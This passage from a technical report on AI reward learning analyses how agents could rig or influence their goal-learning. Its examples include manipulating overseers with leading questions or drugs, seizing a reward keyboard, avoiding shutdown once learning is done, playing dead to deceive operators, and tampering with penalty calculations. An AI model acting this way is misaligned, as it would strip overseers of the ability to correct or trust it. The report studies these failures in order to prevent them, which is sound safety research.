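*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains this with a ghost that waits until the child has decided which parent to ask, then possesses that parent and gives its own opinion. If the parents were equally likely to say "banker" before the possession, the child can't distinguish the haunted family from the original one by asking. But in the haunted family there is a single fact to discover, the ghost's opinion. This also avoids the instability that came from overhearing the father, because anything the child learns about the ghost changes what the child expects from both parents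 together.

The same trick works for chess, in a version added by this report. A ghost favours white or black and, after seeing whether the agent pressed the switch, makes the coin land so that the agent ends up with the ghost's goal. The process is now uninfluenceable, yet the agent still presses the switch and loses on purpose. The only change is that the list of possible environments now includes some where the coin responds to the switch. A designer who wants the test to provide protection therefore has to decide which environments are believable.

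The proof sometimes relies on environments that nobody would believe in. In one variant, both parents write down their answers before the child chooses whom to obey, and the child sees both answers afterwards. To make this process uninfluenceable, Armstrong and colleagues add twelve impossible environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written.

The goals can be strange too. For the ordinary version, in which all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the construction assigns the following goal to the world where both parents would say "banker":

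$$\tfrac32 R_B-\tfrac12 R_D.$$

$R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker and doctor reward functions. When the parents disagree, the goal is half of each. After the mother says "banker", these two worlds are equally likely, and their goals average to $R_B$, as they should. Another solution that works equally well assigns $2R_B$ when both would say "banker" and zero when they disagree.

This matters for a cautious agent because only the averages match. With banking worth 10 and medicine worth 1, the two goals left after the mother's answer are worth 14.5 and 5.5. An expected-value agent scores their average, 10, as it would have in the original process. A maximin agent that treats them as the remaining interpretations scores 5.5, so the theorem doesn't extend to maximin agents. These scores are this report's own calculations.

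### An irrelevant coin toss

Suppose the council in the park example tosses a coin instead of working out what the town meant. It announces "A" for heads and "B" for tails, and the agent accepts the announcement as final. The result is unrelated to what anyone in the town wanted. The agent's credence in A goes from 1/2 to either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its expected credence is still 1/2.

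*Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) lists more alarming actions with the same property. An agent could build a robot that randomly rewires people to answer one way or the other, or one that predicts what they will say and rewires them to say the opposite.

Even an agent that maximizes expected value has a reason to welcome the council's coin toss. It can build whatever the coin selects and count the result as 10, although its true average is still 4, the same as if it had remained uncertain. To see what caution adds, suppose that builders have already started on the pool and the agent can't stop them. The pool is worth 10 under A and −2 under B, and no answer can improve any decision. The calculations in this example were added for this report.

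| Agent | Score with no toss | After "A" | After "B" | Average with the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 4 | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| Maximin over the updated set | −2 | 10 | −2 | 4 |

The expected-value agent gains nothing, because its score for the pool, $12p-2$, is linear in its credence $p$ in A, so splitting $p$ into 0 and 1 leaves the average unchanged. The maximin agent's score stays at −2 as long as B is possible and jumps to 10 when $p$ reaches 1. A 50% chance of that jump is worth 6 to the agent, although the park will be the same however the coin lands. As *Learning and manipulating learning* points out, an agent that can't shift the expected outcome of a learning process may still be able to change its variance. Maximin over the updated set can reward an agent for increasing that variance even when doing so has no other benefit.

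If the toss carries a penalty of 1, the maximin agent still wants it, because its score rises from −2 to 3. The pool is then worth 9 rather than 10 under A, and −3 rather than −2 under B. The agent has sacrificed reward with certainty even though the process was unriggable, so the guarantee that Armstrong and colleagues proved for expected-value agents doesn't hold for it. Results about learning often need a similar restriction. London and Mohseni, for example, cite earlier work showing that the theorem about free information can fail for agents with imprecise probabilities.

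Tests on averages miss the toss as long as the agent can't predict or choose how the coin will land. The stricter version of conservation can detect it. Given that the council would say "A" if it thought the matter through, a careful question takes the agent's credence in A to 1, while the toss leaves it at 1/2 on average. The toss also fails uninfluenceability if a careful answer would also count, because the two could conflict. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* gives a similar example, in which an agent can wait for a human to decide or randomise its own reward. Learning is uninfluenceable if the agent learns only from the human, but not if it accepts either source.

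If only the coin can settle the goal, however, the process is uninfluenceable, because the way the coin will land is a fact about the environment. An agent that passes this test is learning something, but what it learns may have nothing to do with what people want. An agent would also pass if it asked a guard who may be a liar and believed the answer, or if it found out what people want and pursued the opposite. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that is certain it should maximise its teacher's smiling. Its goal never changes, so its process is uninfluenceable, but it has a strong reason to drug the teacher.

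Uninfluenceability also doesn't remove the maximin agent's preference for certainty. If the council announced the truth instead of tossing a coin, every number in the table would be the same, and the agent would still give up as much as 6 to hear an answer it couldn't use. Judging the pool by the fixed set removes that motive, since the pool's score is then −2 with or without an answer. None of these tests can detect steering such as filling in a pond, because they measure how credences change, and filling in the pond doesn't change the agent's credence in any interpretation.

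### Reading an incentive off a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) uses *causal influence diagrams* to look for incentives. In these diagrams, circles stand for events, squares for decisions and diamonds for utility, which the agent is trying to maximise. Solid arrows show causes, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes a decision.

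An agent can affect only what is downstream of its decisions, and it has a reason to affect only what is upstream of its utility. So if feedback lies on a path from a decision to the utility, the agent may have both the ability and the motive to interfere with it. If every path from the feedback to the utility goes through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent can benefit only by making the feedback more informative. If some path avoids those decisions, the agent may benefit by controlling the feedback's content. Everitt and Hutter count this as an incentive to tamper.

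They illustrate this with a robot that moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area. It can visit an expert, who reports correctly whether the user wants each kind of object, or a fool, who approves of everything. Suppose the user wants diamonds and dislikes rocks, and each object counts as plus or minus 1. To simplify their example, suppose also that only one rock and one diamond are within reach. After visiting the expert, the robot delivers the diamond and scores 1. After visiting the fool, it delivers both and scores 2, but the user gets 1 − 1 = 0. In the diagram, a path runs from the robot's action to the feedback, then to the robot's estimate of the user's wishes, and then directly to its reward.

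In the uninfluenceable version, the reward depends on what the user actually wants, which the robot never observes directly. Feedback can affect the reward only by helping the robot choose better actions. The robot knows that the fool approves of everything, so it learns nothing from the fool's approval and has no reason to seek it.

That works only if the designers correctly specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes, including when the robot has interfered. The robot can't learn this relationship from its data, because it never sees the wishes themselves. If the designers tell it that the expert and the fool are equally credible, it may consult both and average their answers.

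A diagram can also show the problem with the coin toss, although this application is the report's own. If a maximin agent uses the updated set, the overseer's answer determines which interpretations remain, and these directly determine the score. This path doesn't go through the agent's later decisions, so the diagram shows a possible incentive to control the answer even when all the averages are constant. With a fixed set, the path disappears. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Finding that still takes a calculation like the ones for the park.

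Several agents may also interfere with one another's overseers. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) imagines two people, each with an AI assistant, who want different mixtures of two vaccines. One assistant can poison the other person, who then gives no feedback, so the other assistant never learns what to make. Ward suggests training assistants to assume that all people want similar things. Every assistant can then learn something about its own goal from each person's behaviour, which makes watching people more valuable and manipulating them less valuable.

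Ward acknowledges that the assumption may be false, and that an assistant seeking information might interrogate people to get it. Rohin Shah, commenting on the proposal, objects that any benefit is temporary, because once the assistant has learned all it can about its goal, it no longer needs the other person to behave honestly, and the reason to manipulate returns.

### When there is nothing left to ask

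An agent can also stop deferring without manipulating anyone. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty about its goal gives an agent a reason to accept correction only while people know something it could not find out for itself. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group, which hopes to make AI safe by having it learn people's preferences.

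The park illustrates the argument, with numbers invented here. An expected-value agent that is unsure whether the town meant A or B can get 4 by acting alone. The town's gardeners are less skilled but know what was meant, and would get 6. If those were the only options, the agent would let the town switch it off. But it could also stay on, watch the gardeners until it knew what they were trying to do, and then do it better. That is worth 9, the full value of 10 minus 1 for watching. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off even before it has learned anything.

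Making the gardeners' behaviour harder to interpret wouldn't help much. If it revealed nothing about the goal, the agent would have less reason to think the gardeners served that goal well. If the gardeners could do something that was good under both interpretations, a more capable agent could probably do something better under both. And if no evidence could settle which interpretation was right, the agent would eventually stop looking for it and maximise its weighted average of the two, much as if that average had been its goal all along.

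Defenders of assistance games answer that the agent might be right to stay on. If the true interpretation is on its list, and it learns which one it is, the town gets 9 instead of 6. Refusing to be switched off is a mistake only if the agent's beliefs are wrong, and a more capable agent should make fewer such mistakes. They attribute the trouble to leaving the true interpretation off the list, or to commercial pressure to build systems that act effectively without holding accurate beliefs, rather than to the idea of uncertainty about goals.

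The other side replies that this concedes the main point. People want an AI system to accept correction because they may not know how to write a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given all the evidence. If uncertainty about the goal keeps the agent correctable only when that procedure is sound, it can't also protect against an unsound one. The reply seems right about an agent that has finished learning, but it leaves open how soon that would happen. Uncertainty could still be useful for a long time, or research on human thinking might advance quickly enough to give each generation of AI systems a good enough procedure.

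Suppose, in the storm water example, that interpretation C, which includes protecting the houses, was never on the agent's list. The agent correctly learns that the town would rather have a pool than a reserve, and becomes certain of A. When a resident with a flooded cellar tells it to stop, it can only conclude that the resident is mistaken, because no evidence can raise a credence that starts at zero. The town could keep the right to add interpretations while the agent is running. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the agent might have a reason to influence which ones the town adds.

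## Changing the rule to remove the incentive

An agent benefits from changing the answer about what its goal is only if it then follows that answer. Designers can remove the incentive by having the agent follow an answer that its actions cannot change, or by compensating it exactly, so that every answer is worth the same to it.

### Following the answer people would have given

Armstrong and colleagues explain the first approach with an envelope that contains the agent's reward function. The designers could tell the agent to maximise one of three things:

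- **What somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago.** The agent can't change the past, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.
- **What the envelope will contain in an hour.** The agent can write its own message, so the process is riggable.
- **What somebody would have written within the hour if nobody had turned the agent on.** The process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write a message, but its own message tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

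The third instruction lets designers switch the agent on before they have settled its goal. To build such an agent, take any learning process $\rho$ and choose a default policy $\pi$. For each possible environment $\mu$, work out what would have happened under $\pi$ and what $\rho$ would have concluded from it:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho).$$

The policy the agent actually follows doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the agent can learn more about $\mu$ but can't change the result through its actions. The counterfactual agent in the gridworld works this way, and its default is to walk straight to the mother.

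Doing nothing would be a poor default here, although it often suits the agreement rule. If the child's default were to stand still, it would never ask anyone, and the formula would give each career a probability of 1/2 in every environment, whatever the evidence. The default therefore has to include a question, and designers have to word it well, because the agent learns how people would have answered that question, even if it is a leading one.

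The agent usually can't observe the counterfactual answer, so it has to infer it from what people say now. This gives it a reason not to pressure them, because a reply given under pressure is poor evidence of what they would have said otherwise. But the same rule also makes the agent discount people's second thoughts. Suppose the town council would have asked for a pool if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent builds the pool, cellars flood, and the council tells it to stop. If the agent had never run, no cellars would have flooded and the council wouldn't have changed its mind. The agent therefore treats the protest only as evidence about what the council would have asked for, which is still a pool.

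Designers of a process that involves "asking a parent" also have to define "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues point out that this could require solving the symbol grounding problem, the problem of tying a program's symbols to things in the world. A poor definition might count a question spoken in an empty room as asking a parent. They warn that correcting the definition at run time would almost certainly make the process riggable. Designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, when they know least about how the agent will behave. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some "almost unriggable" process would be easier to specify and modify.

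They also give an algebraic repair, which corrects the reward function after each observation so that its average stays where the default policy would have put it. In their example, one action always leads to reward function $R$, while another lets a random observation choose between $R$ and $R'$. If the first action is the default, the repaired process responds to the second with either

$$\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'\quad\text{or}\quad\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'.$$

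These average to $R$, as they should, but the first is a strange goal. If $R$ and $R'$ were interpretations A and B in the park, the first goal would assign 16 to the pool and −8 to the nature reserve (figures added here). An agent with that goal would lose reward for anything B favoured, a penalty found in neither interpretation. The repair also guarantees only unriggability, so an agent could still reverse its goal, as the chess player did.

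A maximin agent that learns from counterfactual answers can still prefer certainty, as it can with any other uninfluenceable learning process. Designers who want caution therefore need to fix the set of interpretations as well as the source of answers.

### Making every answer worth the same

The second approach lets the agent's actions affect the answer but cancels the profit. Armstrong calls it *value-change indifference*. Suppose the agent has utility function $u$ and is about to receive a signal to switch to $v$. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. Write $u\to v$ for the signal getting through and $u\to u$ for the signal being blocked. When the signal arrives, the agent's overall utility becomes

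$$U=v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u)+C,$$

where $C$ contains the constants left over from earlier changes. The second term takes away what the agent expects to gain from its new goal. The third pays it what it would have expected from keeping the old one. Both are constants once the change has happened, so from then on the agent simply maximises $v$.

The figures below apply Armstrong's formula to the Cake or Death problem, where staying silent is worth 1.5 to the agent, to show how the terms cancel.

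| Answer | Expected value of the new goal | Amount subtracted | Amount added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cake" | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Death" | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No answer | (keeps its old goal) | – | – | 1.5 |

The agent has no reason to avoid the programmer who will say "cake" or to seek out someone who will say "death". Armstrong also proves that it gains nothing by acting before the change to make a future goal easier to achieve. It doesn't prepare for the change at all. If it can increase $u$ either now or later, it chooses whichever increase is larger, even when it knows that it will have stopped caring about $u$ by the later time.

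The agent plans as though the signal will fail, while knowing that it almost certainly won't, because indifference changes only what the agent values. Armstrong first developed indifference for off switches, where people had suggested making an AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. He objected that "nobody will press the button" is hard to define, and that giving a potential superintelligence false beliefs could have unpredictable results.

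This change also removes good reasons for asking. An ordinary agent that couldn't predict the answer valued the question at 2. The indifferent agent values it at 1.5, the same as staying silent, so even a tiny penalty will stop it from asking. Someone else has to make sure that the answers arrive. Armstrong notes that designers could add a preference for learning. The agent would then no longer be exactly indifferent, but they could calculate the size of the deviation.

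The agent also has no reason to maintain the machinery that updates its goal, because it values a future in which the signal never arrives exactly as much as one in which it does. It might take the machinery apart for raw materials, or build a helper that lacks it. Armstrong recommends combining indifference with more active safeguards. He also acknowledges that the agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. For example, if it follows interpretation A today and knows it will switch to B next month, it would ruin every possible reserve site to make the pool slightly better.

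*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes how an agent that plans as though its off switch did nothing could still learn to deceive. If the agent finds out that its operator expects the switch to work and would scrap an agent whose switch failed, it may play dead when the operator presses the switch. Playing dead loses reward, so the agent may also try to persuade people or gain power to avoid having to do it.

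Making an agent indifferent to changes to itself doesn't make it indifferent to changes to other agents. *Indifference*, a post on systems with several agents, gives the example of two self-driving cars training on a cold track for a race in the tropics. If a car skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it, because they don't want it to learn habits that are useful only on ice. Each car then learns to force the other onto the ice so that it can win, and the other car counts no loss because it is compensated.

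The post proposes compensating every agent whenever any agent's goal changes. Suppose each car has an even chance of winning and a win is worth 1 (this report's numbers). Forcing the other car onto the ice raises the attacker's expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so the compensation subtracts 0.5 from the attacker's reward and adds 0.5 to the victim's. Designers have to predict how all the agents will behave to calculate these amounts. A commenter on the post objects that an agent who joins later could upset the balance.

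### What the repairs do to steering

Neither repair stops an agent from filling in the pond. Counterfactual answers affect only the agent's credences in A and B, and filling in the pond does not change those credences.

Indifference can make the problem worse. Suppose the agent currently scores each outcome by the lower of its values under A and B, which is itself a utility function, and will switch to whichever interpretation the council names next month. An ordinary agent would see that a truthful answer could raise the park's value from 3 to 10, and might wait. The indifferent agent plans as though the answer will never get through. For that agent, waiting leads only to the same meadow a month later, so it fills in the pond now if the delay carries any penalty at all. (This application is an addition made here.)

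A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's score when it destroys options. For each interpretation of the goal, we measure how far the best achievable value falls compared with doing nothing. The penalty is the largest of these falls multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The table applies this invented penalty to the park, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Plan | Score before the penalty | Largest fall in achievable value | Score after the penalty |
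|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the park alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill in the pond without asking | 3 | 7 | −0.5 |
| Build the pool after a truthful "A" | 10 | 12, under B | 4 |

The agent no longer fills in the pond, but it will still build the pool once it has an answer, as long as asking reduces its score by less than 4. Any weight between 3/7 and 5/6 gives the same ordering when asking doesn't reduce the score. If the meadow were worth more than about 4.5 under both interpretations, no weight would work, because any penalty large enough to save the pond would also stop the agent from building a pool the town had asked for.

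The last row counts the loss under B even though the town has said it meant A. If the penalty used the updated set instead, the answer "A" would save the agent a further 6, whether or not it was true. A penalty meant to discourage steering would then give the agent another reason to influence the town's answers.

With the fixed set, the penalty may protect things that nobody listed. The agent leaves the pond in place because A and B both have a use for it, so the pond continues to keep storm water out of the cellars. Creating a meadow in the empty field next door carries no penalty. The penalty protects a missing interpretation only where that interpretation depends on the same things as the listed ones, and it relies on an honest estimate of what remains achievable.

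*Consistent Plato* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent could corrupt such an estimate. If a program calculates the penalty, the agent can rewrite the program to report a small one. If it can't change the program, the agent can improve its predictions about everything except the penalty, then use this better understanding to get around its crude estimate of the penalty. Armstrong suggests defining the penalty by an ideal calculation that both the program and the agent only approximate. The agent would then have to reduce the true penalty rather than the recorded one. He calls the idea somewhat underdeveloped.

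Designers could also widen the set of interpretations, for example by adding the one about storm water, so that fewer states satisfy all of them. But each added interpretation can rule out more actions, which makes inaction more likely, as with ParetoUD. A maximin agent with a wide set also still has a reason to steer towards states where its interpretations agree.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that apply the maximin rule to a set of "admissible evaluators". They average over ordinary uncertainty but not over the ambiguity that the set represents. The paper recommends this for cases where the agent's models may be wrong or the environment may respond to the agent's policy, as an overseer would. Someone still has to choose the right evaluators for the set, and they can't include objections they haven't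 thought of.

### An agent that expects the worst from anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, get around this by starting with so many models that every unforeseen event is a disaster in at least one of them. Their *pessimistic agent* has a prior over a countable collection of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models in order until together they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief, and picks the policy

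$$\pi^\beta_t\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta_t}V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}),$$

where $\mathcal M^\beta_t$ is that set of models and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the discounted reward that model $\nu$ predicts for policy $\pi$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The models differ about goals as well as facts. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent whose operators type in its reward at a keyboard. In one model the reward is whatever number somebody types, and in another it is how satisfied the operators are. Both fit the evidence as long as the operators type how satisfied they really are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that includes both models expects little reward from seizing it, because the operators would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument and don't regard the matter as settled.

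An agent this wary would rarely try anything, so it also has a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent decides whether to hand over its next action as follows:

1. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs.
2. It calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world.
3. It hands over if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin.
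4. It also hands over whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

The probability that the agent hands over to the mentor tends to zero over time, and the value of the agent's own policy comes to match or exceed the mentor's.

#### The precedent theorem

The safety result concerns any event $E$ that a program can recognise from the agent's history within certain limits on computing time and memory. Designers don't have to name the event or know that it would be bad. The agent's collection of models includes a twin of the true world $\mu$, called $\mu_E$, that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives no reward from then on.

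Until $E$ happens, the twin makes the same predictions as the truth, so evidence cannot lower its weight relative to the truth's. The agent always includes the twin among its chosen models if the twin's weight is above $1-\beta$. While the twin is included, any action that triggers $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore prefers any action with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, it hands over to the mentor.

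The guarantee can fail only if misleading evidence reduces the twin's weight too far. That is unlikely, because the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$, and the twin's weight falls in proportion. Cohen and Hutter conclude that

$$P(\text{the agent itself causes the first }E)\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the twin's starting weight.

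Suppose $\beta$ is 0.999 and the twin starts with a weight of 0.01. It can drop out only if its weight falls to 0.001, a tenth of where it began, so the failure probability is at most $0.001/0.01=0.1$. This covers the agent's whole lifetime rather than a single step. Raising $\beta$ to 0.9999 reduces the bound to 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the formula gives 5, which is no guarantee at all. If the twin started with a weight of one in a million, even a 10% bound would require $\beta$ to be 0.9999999. (These are illustrative figures, and none of them comes from a working system.)

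Cohen and Hutter's corollary "Change is useless" applies the same reasoning to incentives. An event is *possibly instrumentally useful* if some future plan that causes it has a positive value. With at least the probability given by the theorem, no event that has yet to happen is useful in this sense to the pessimistic agent, because every such plan has a value of zero under the twin from the event onwards.

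Making the agent pessimistic addresses both steering and answer shaping, provided that the intervention is new. If nobody has ever filled in a pond, drugged an overseer or taken over the channel that carries the overseer's answers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent sees nothing to gain from being the first, even though the designers forgot about storm water. But the agent is just as wary of harmless actions that it has never seen anyone take. If it has never seen anyone ask the council a question, for example, the mentor may have to ask one first.

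#### Familiar ways of influencing people

Leading questions, however, are common. Once the agent has seen one and continued to receive reward, it can rule out the twin in which such questions end all reward, so the theorem no longer applies to leading questions.

The agent may still be wary of a more specific event, such as asking a tired councillor a leading question about the pond. Any moment is new if described in enough detail, but a longer description usually has a lower starting weight, so the agent considers it only if $\beta$ is closer to 1. If designers raise $\beta$ enough to rule out subtle manipulation, they will also rule out much ordinary work.

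The mentor can also complete something that the agent began. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward as tails. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, and an outside observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This hasn't happened before, so by the precedent theorem, an agent with $\beta$ close enough to 1 probably won't make the choice that brings the observer to 99%. The observer still reaches 99%, so the mentor probably makes that choice.

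That inference is this report's own, and it also applies to overseers. An agent could ask a long series of familiar questions, each slightly slanted, until the overseer is about to change their mind. The mentor might then innocently ask the last question, and the guarantee would technically still hold.

#### What the agent expects to happen when it asks

An agent that foresaw its own requests for help might try to influence the mentor in advance. The pessimistic agent's planning formula doesn't seem to account for future requests. It evaluates each policy as if the agent would follow it indefinitely, with no branch in which the mentor takes over. The algorithm in the appendix likewise selects the agent's best action at each future step, and only afterwards determines whether to ask for help. Cohen and Hutter don't discuss this, so it is an interpretation of their formulas.

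If it is right, the agent sees no benefit in making the mentor more lenient and no harm in a future interruption. The agent also can't plan around help that it will receive. It plans much like the indifferent agent, which ignores the coming change of goal. The mentor may still affect the agent's reward in other ways, for example by typing it on a keyboard, so the agent could have a reason to influence the mentor by familiar means.

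The formula also avoids rewarding the agent for shrinking the set of models used to evaluate its plans. The agent selects its models again at every step, but it evaluates the whole of today's plan with the models it has today. Planning a conversation that would rule out an inconvenient model tomorrow doesn't remove that model from today's evaluation.

### Getting caution from an average

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is a direct successor to the pessimistic agent, but it maximises an ordinary Bayesian average. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new, hence the "golden handcuffs" in the paper's title. If the value it expects from its best policy falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. It also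 hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn what the mentors can do.

Suppose the agent gives a probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ from now on. Its expected value is then at most

$$(1-p)-Lp=1-(L+1)p,$$

so it is certain to hand over if $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. With $L$ at 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough. The agent acts almost as if it took the worst case seriously, yet its score is still an average, so it has no reason to pay for a meaningless coin toss just to reach certainty.

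The safety guarantee is also firmer. For any event that a short enough program can recognise, the optimising part of the agent never causes it before a mentor does. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem, this doesn't allow for a small chance of failure. It also gives some protection after the first occurrence. If $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, the optimising part can cause the $n$th occurrence only if

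$$n\,(\log_2(n+1))^2\ >\ L\cdot2^{-K-c},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the right-hand side were 1,000, for instance, mentors would have to be responsible for at least the first 36 occurrences (a calculation made here). The agent would be slow to copy a mentor who had once bribed a councillor. It would not be slow to ask leading questions if its mentors asked them every day.

Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the $L$ needed for the same protection, and a large $L$ can mean many interruptions. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of times the agent hands over for safety is at most

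$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment. With $L=1{,}000$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $w(\mu)=0.01$, this comes to about 460,000. That is an upper limit, and the actual number could be far smaller, but it doesn't promise the mentors much rest.

In exchange, the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better, at all but a shrinking fraction of steps. Cohen and Hutter could prove only that their agent eventually reaches this level of performance. Neither agent is practical, and Ebtekar and Cohen's is not even computable, although they hope neural networks can approximate it.

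They acknowledge other weaknesses. The agent may never reach a superhuman result if that would be a new kind of event. Mentors have to avoid disaster from whatever position the agent has left them in. The agent could build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Like the pessimistic agent, it plans as though it would never hand over control. They expect it to be more robust than an agent that ignores its off switch, because it hands over control when its own expectations are low, and the mentor can then redirect it or shut it down.

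Keeping track of uncertainty is not enough to make an agent cautious. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that weighs competing theories by how well they fit the data and how simple they are, then uses them to answer questions. This should make it less likely to give a confident, harmful answer when several explanations remain plausible. If such a system reported that A and B were equally likely, people would still have to decide what to do about the pond. Giving its probabilities to an agent that maximises over an updated set would restore the incentive to remove the ambiguity.

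### Asking because a situation is unfamiliar

Other recent guarantees rely on a rule for when to fall back on a safe policy or a human. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), an agent starts with a policy known to be safe and tries to learn a better one. Before each action, it adds up the harm so far, the immediate harm from the action, and a worst-case estimate of the harm from then returning to the safe policy. It takes the action only if the total is within a budget. If the budget were 10 and the three amounts were 4, 1 and 6, the total would be 11, so the agent would use the safe policy instead. The method keeps every episode within the budget with a probability chosen in advance. It would restrain answer shaping only if the designers had counted influence on the overseer as a harm.

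*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that the agent starts with a safe policy. The paper begins with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward. No agent can tell which is which without help. The paper's agent may ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do in the current state. The paper assumes that an action the mentor recommends in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state.

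At each step, the agent works out what an ordinary learning algorithm would do. If the current state is too far from any earlier one in which the mentor recommended that action, the agent asks for help. Otherwise, it does what the algorithm suggests, although the algorithm sometimes asks for help too. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's goes to zero as the run gets longer, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. They believe this may be the first proof that an agent can become self-sufficient while earning high reward in an unknown, unbounded environment where some mistakes are permanent.

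Self-sufficiency can take a long time. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a state, the limit on requests over $T$ steps grows as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 requests in a million steps when $n$ is 1, and about 530,000 when $n$ is 10 (calculated here). Describing a town and its council would take far more than ten numbers.

This rule for asking removes one incentive that the deference rule creates. The agent decides whether to ask based on how far it is from familiar states, regardless of what the answer would let it do, so it cannot put off an inconvenient question or look for a more agreeable mentor. But the proof avoids much of the problem of answer shaping by assuming that the environment fixes the mentor's policy at the start, so that the mentor always recommends the same action in the same state. Even under this assumption, an agent could change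 the recommendation by changing the state if the state includes the mentor's mood or opinions.

The measure of similarity matters too. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots over 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as alike. Similarly, a leading question to an overseer may differ from a neutral one by a single word, and an agent that compares only the wording would treat it as familiar.

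## Looking for the behaviour in trained AI systems

A trained system might fill in a pond or ask a leading question because it learned a habit from its training data or misread the task, rather than to remove ambiguity in its goal. To show that ambiguity is the reason, an experimenter has to leave the act available, remove what the agent gains by making its interpretations agree or by changing the overseer's answer, and see whether the agent stops.

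Showing that an agent misleads people doesn't show that it does so to influence their judgement. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a 2024 podcast interview, Emmons discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what people rate highly. His example is a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. Emmons and his co-authors call this *deceptive inflation* if the parents overestimate the result by more than they would under the policy that is truly best for them, and the result also looks better to them than that policy's result would. The definition makes no claims about what goes on inside the agent, which suits systems that learn by trial and error. But meeting the definition doesn't show whether the child would still have swept the dirt under the couch if nobody was going to inspect the floor.

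### A test with numbers

The park example can be turned into a test in which a language model controls the work through software tools. The test and its numbers are original to this report. The model can leave the park alone, build the pool, fence off the reserve, fill in the pond to make a meadow, or ask the council, which answers truthfully. It may not toss a coin. As before, the pool and the reserve are each worth 10 under one interpretation and −2 under the other. The experimenter varies the penalty for asking and the value of the meadow. In some runs the model is told to maximise the average value over the two interpretations, and in others to maximise the lower of the two values.

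| Penalty for asking | Value of the meadow | Told to maximise the average | Told to maximise the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 under both | Asks (8) | Asks (8) |
| 8 | 3 under both | Builds the pool or the reserve (4) | Fills in the pond (3) |
| 8 | 8 under A, −2 under B | Builds the pool or the reserve (4) | Asks (2) |

When the penalty is 8, the meadow has an average value of 3 whether or not A and B agree about it. A model that fills in the pond because it associates parks with meadows should do so in both cases. If the model stops filling in the pond when the agreement disappears, and only under the maximin instruction, the agreement was probably the reason. An agreement rule that picks the best average among the permitted plans predicts the same choices as maximin. The experimenter could also offer an empty field where a meadow would be worth just as much. Neither rule favours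 the pond as the site, so the payoffs wouldn't explain why a model still filled it in.

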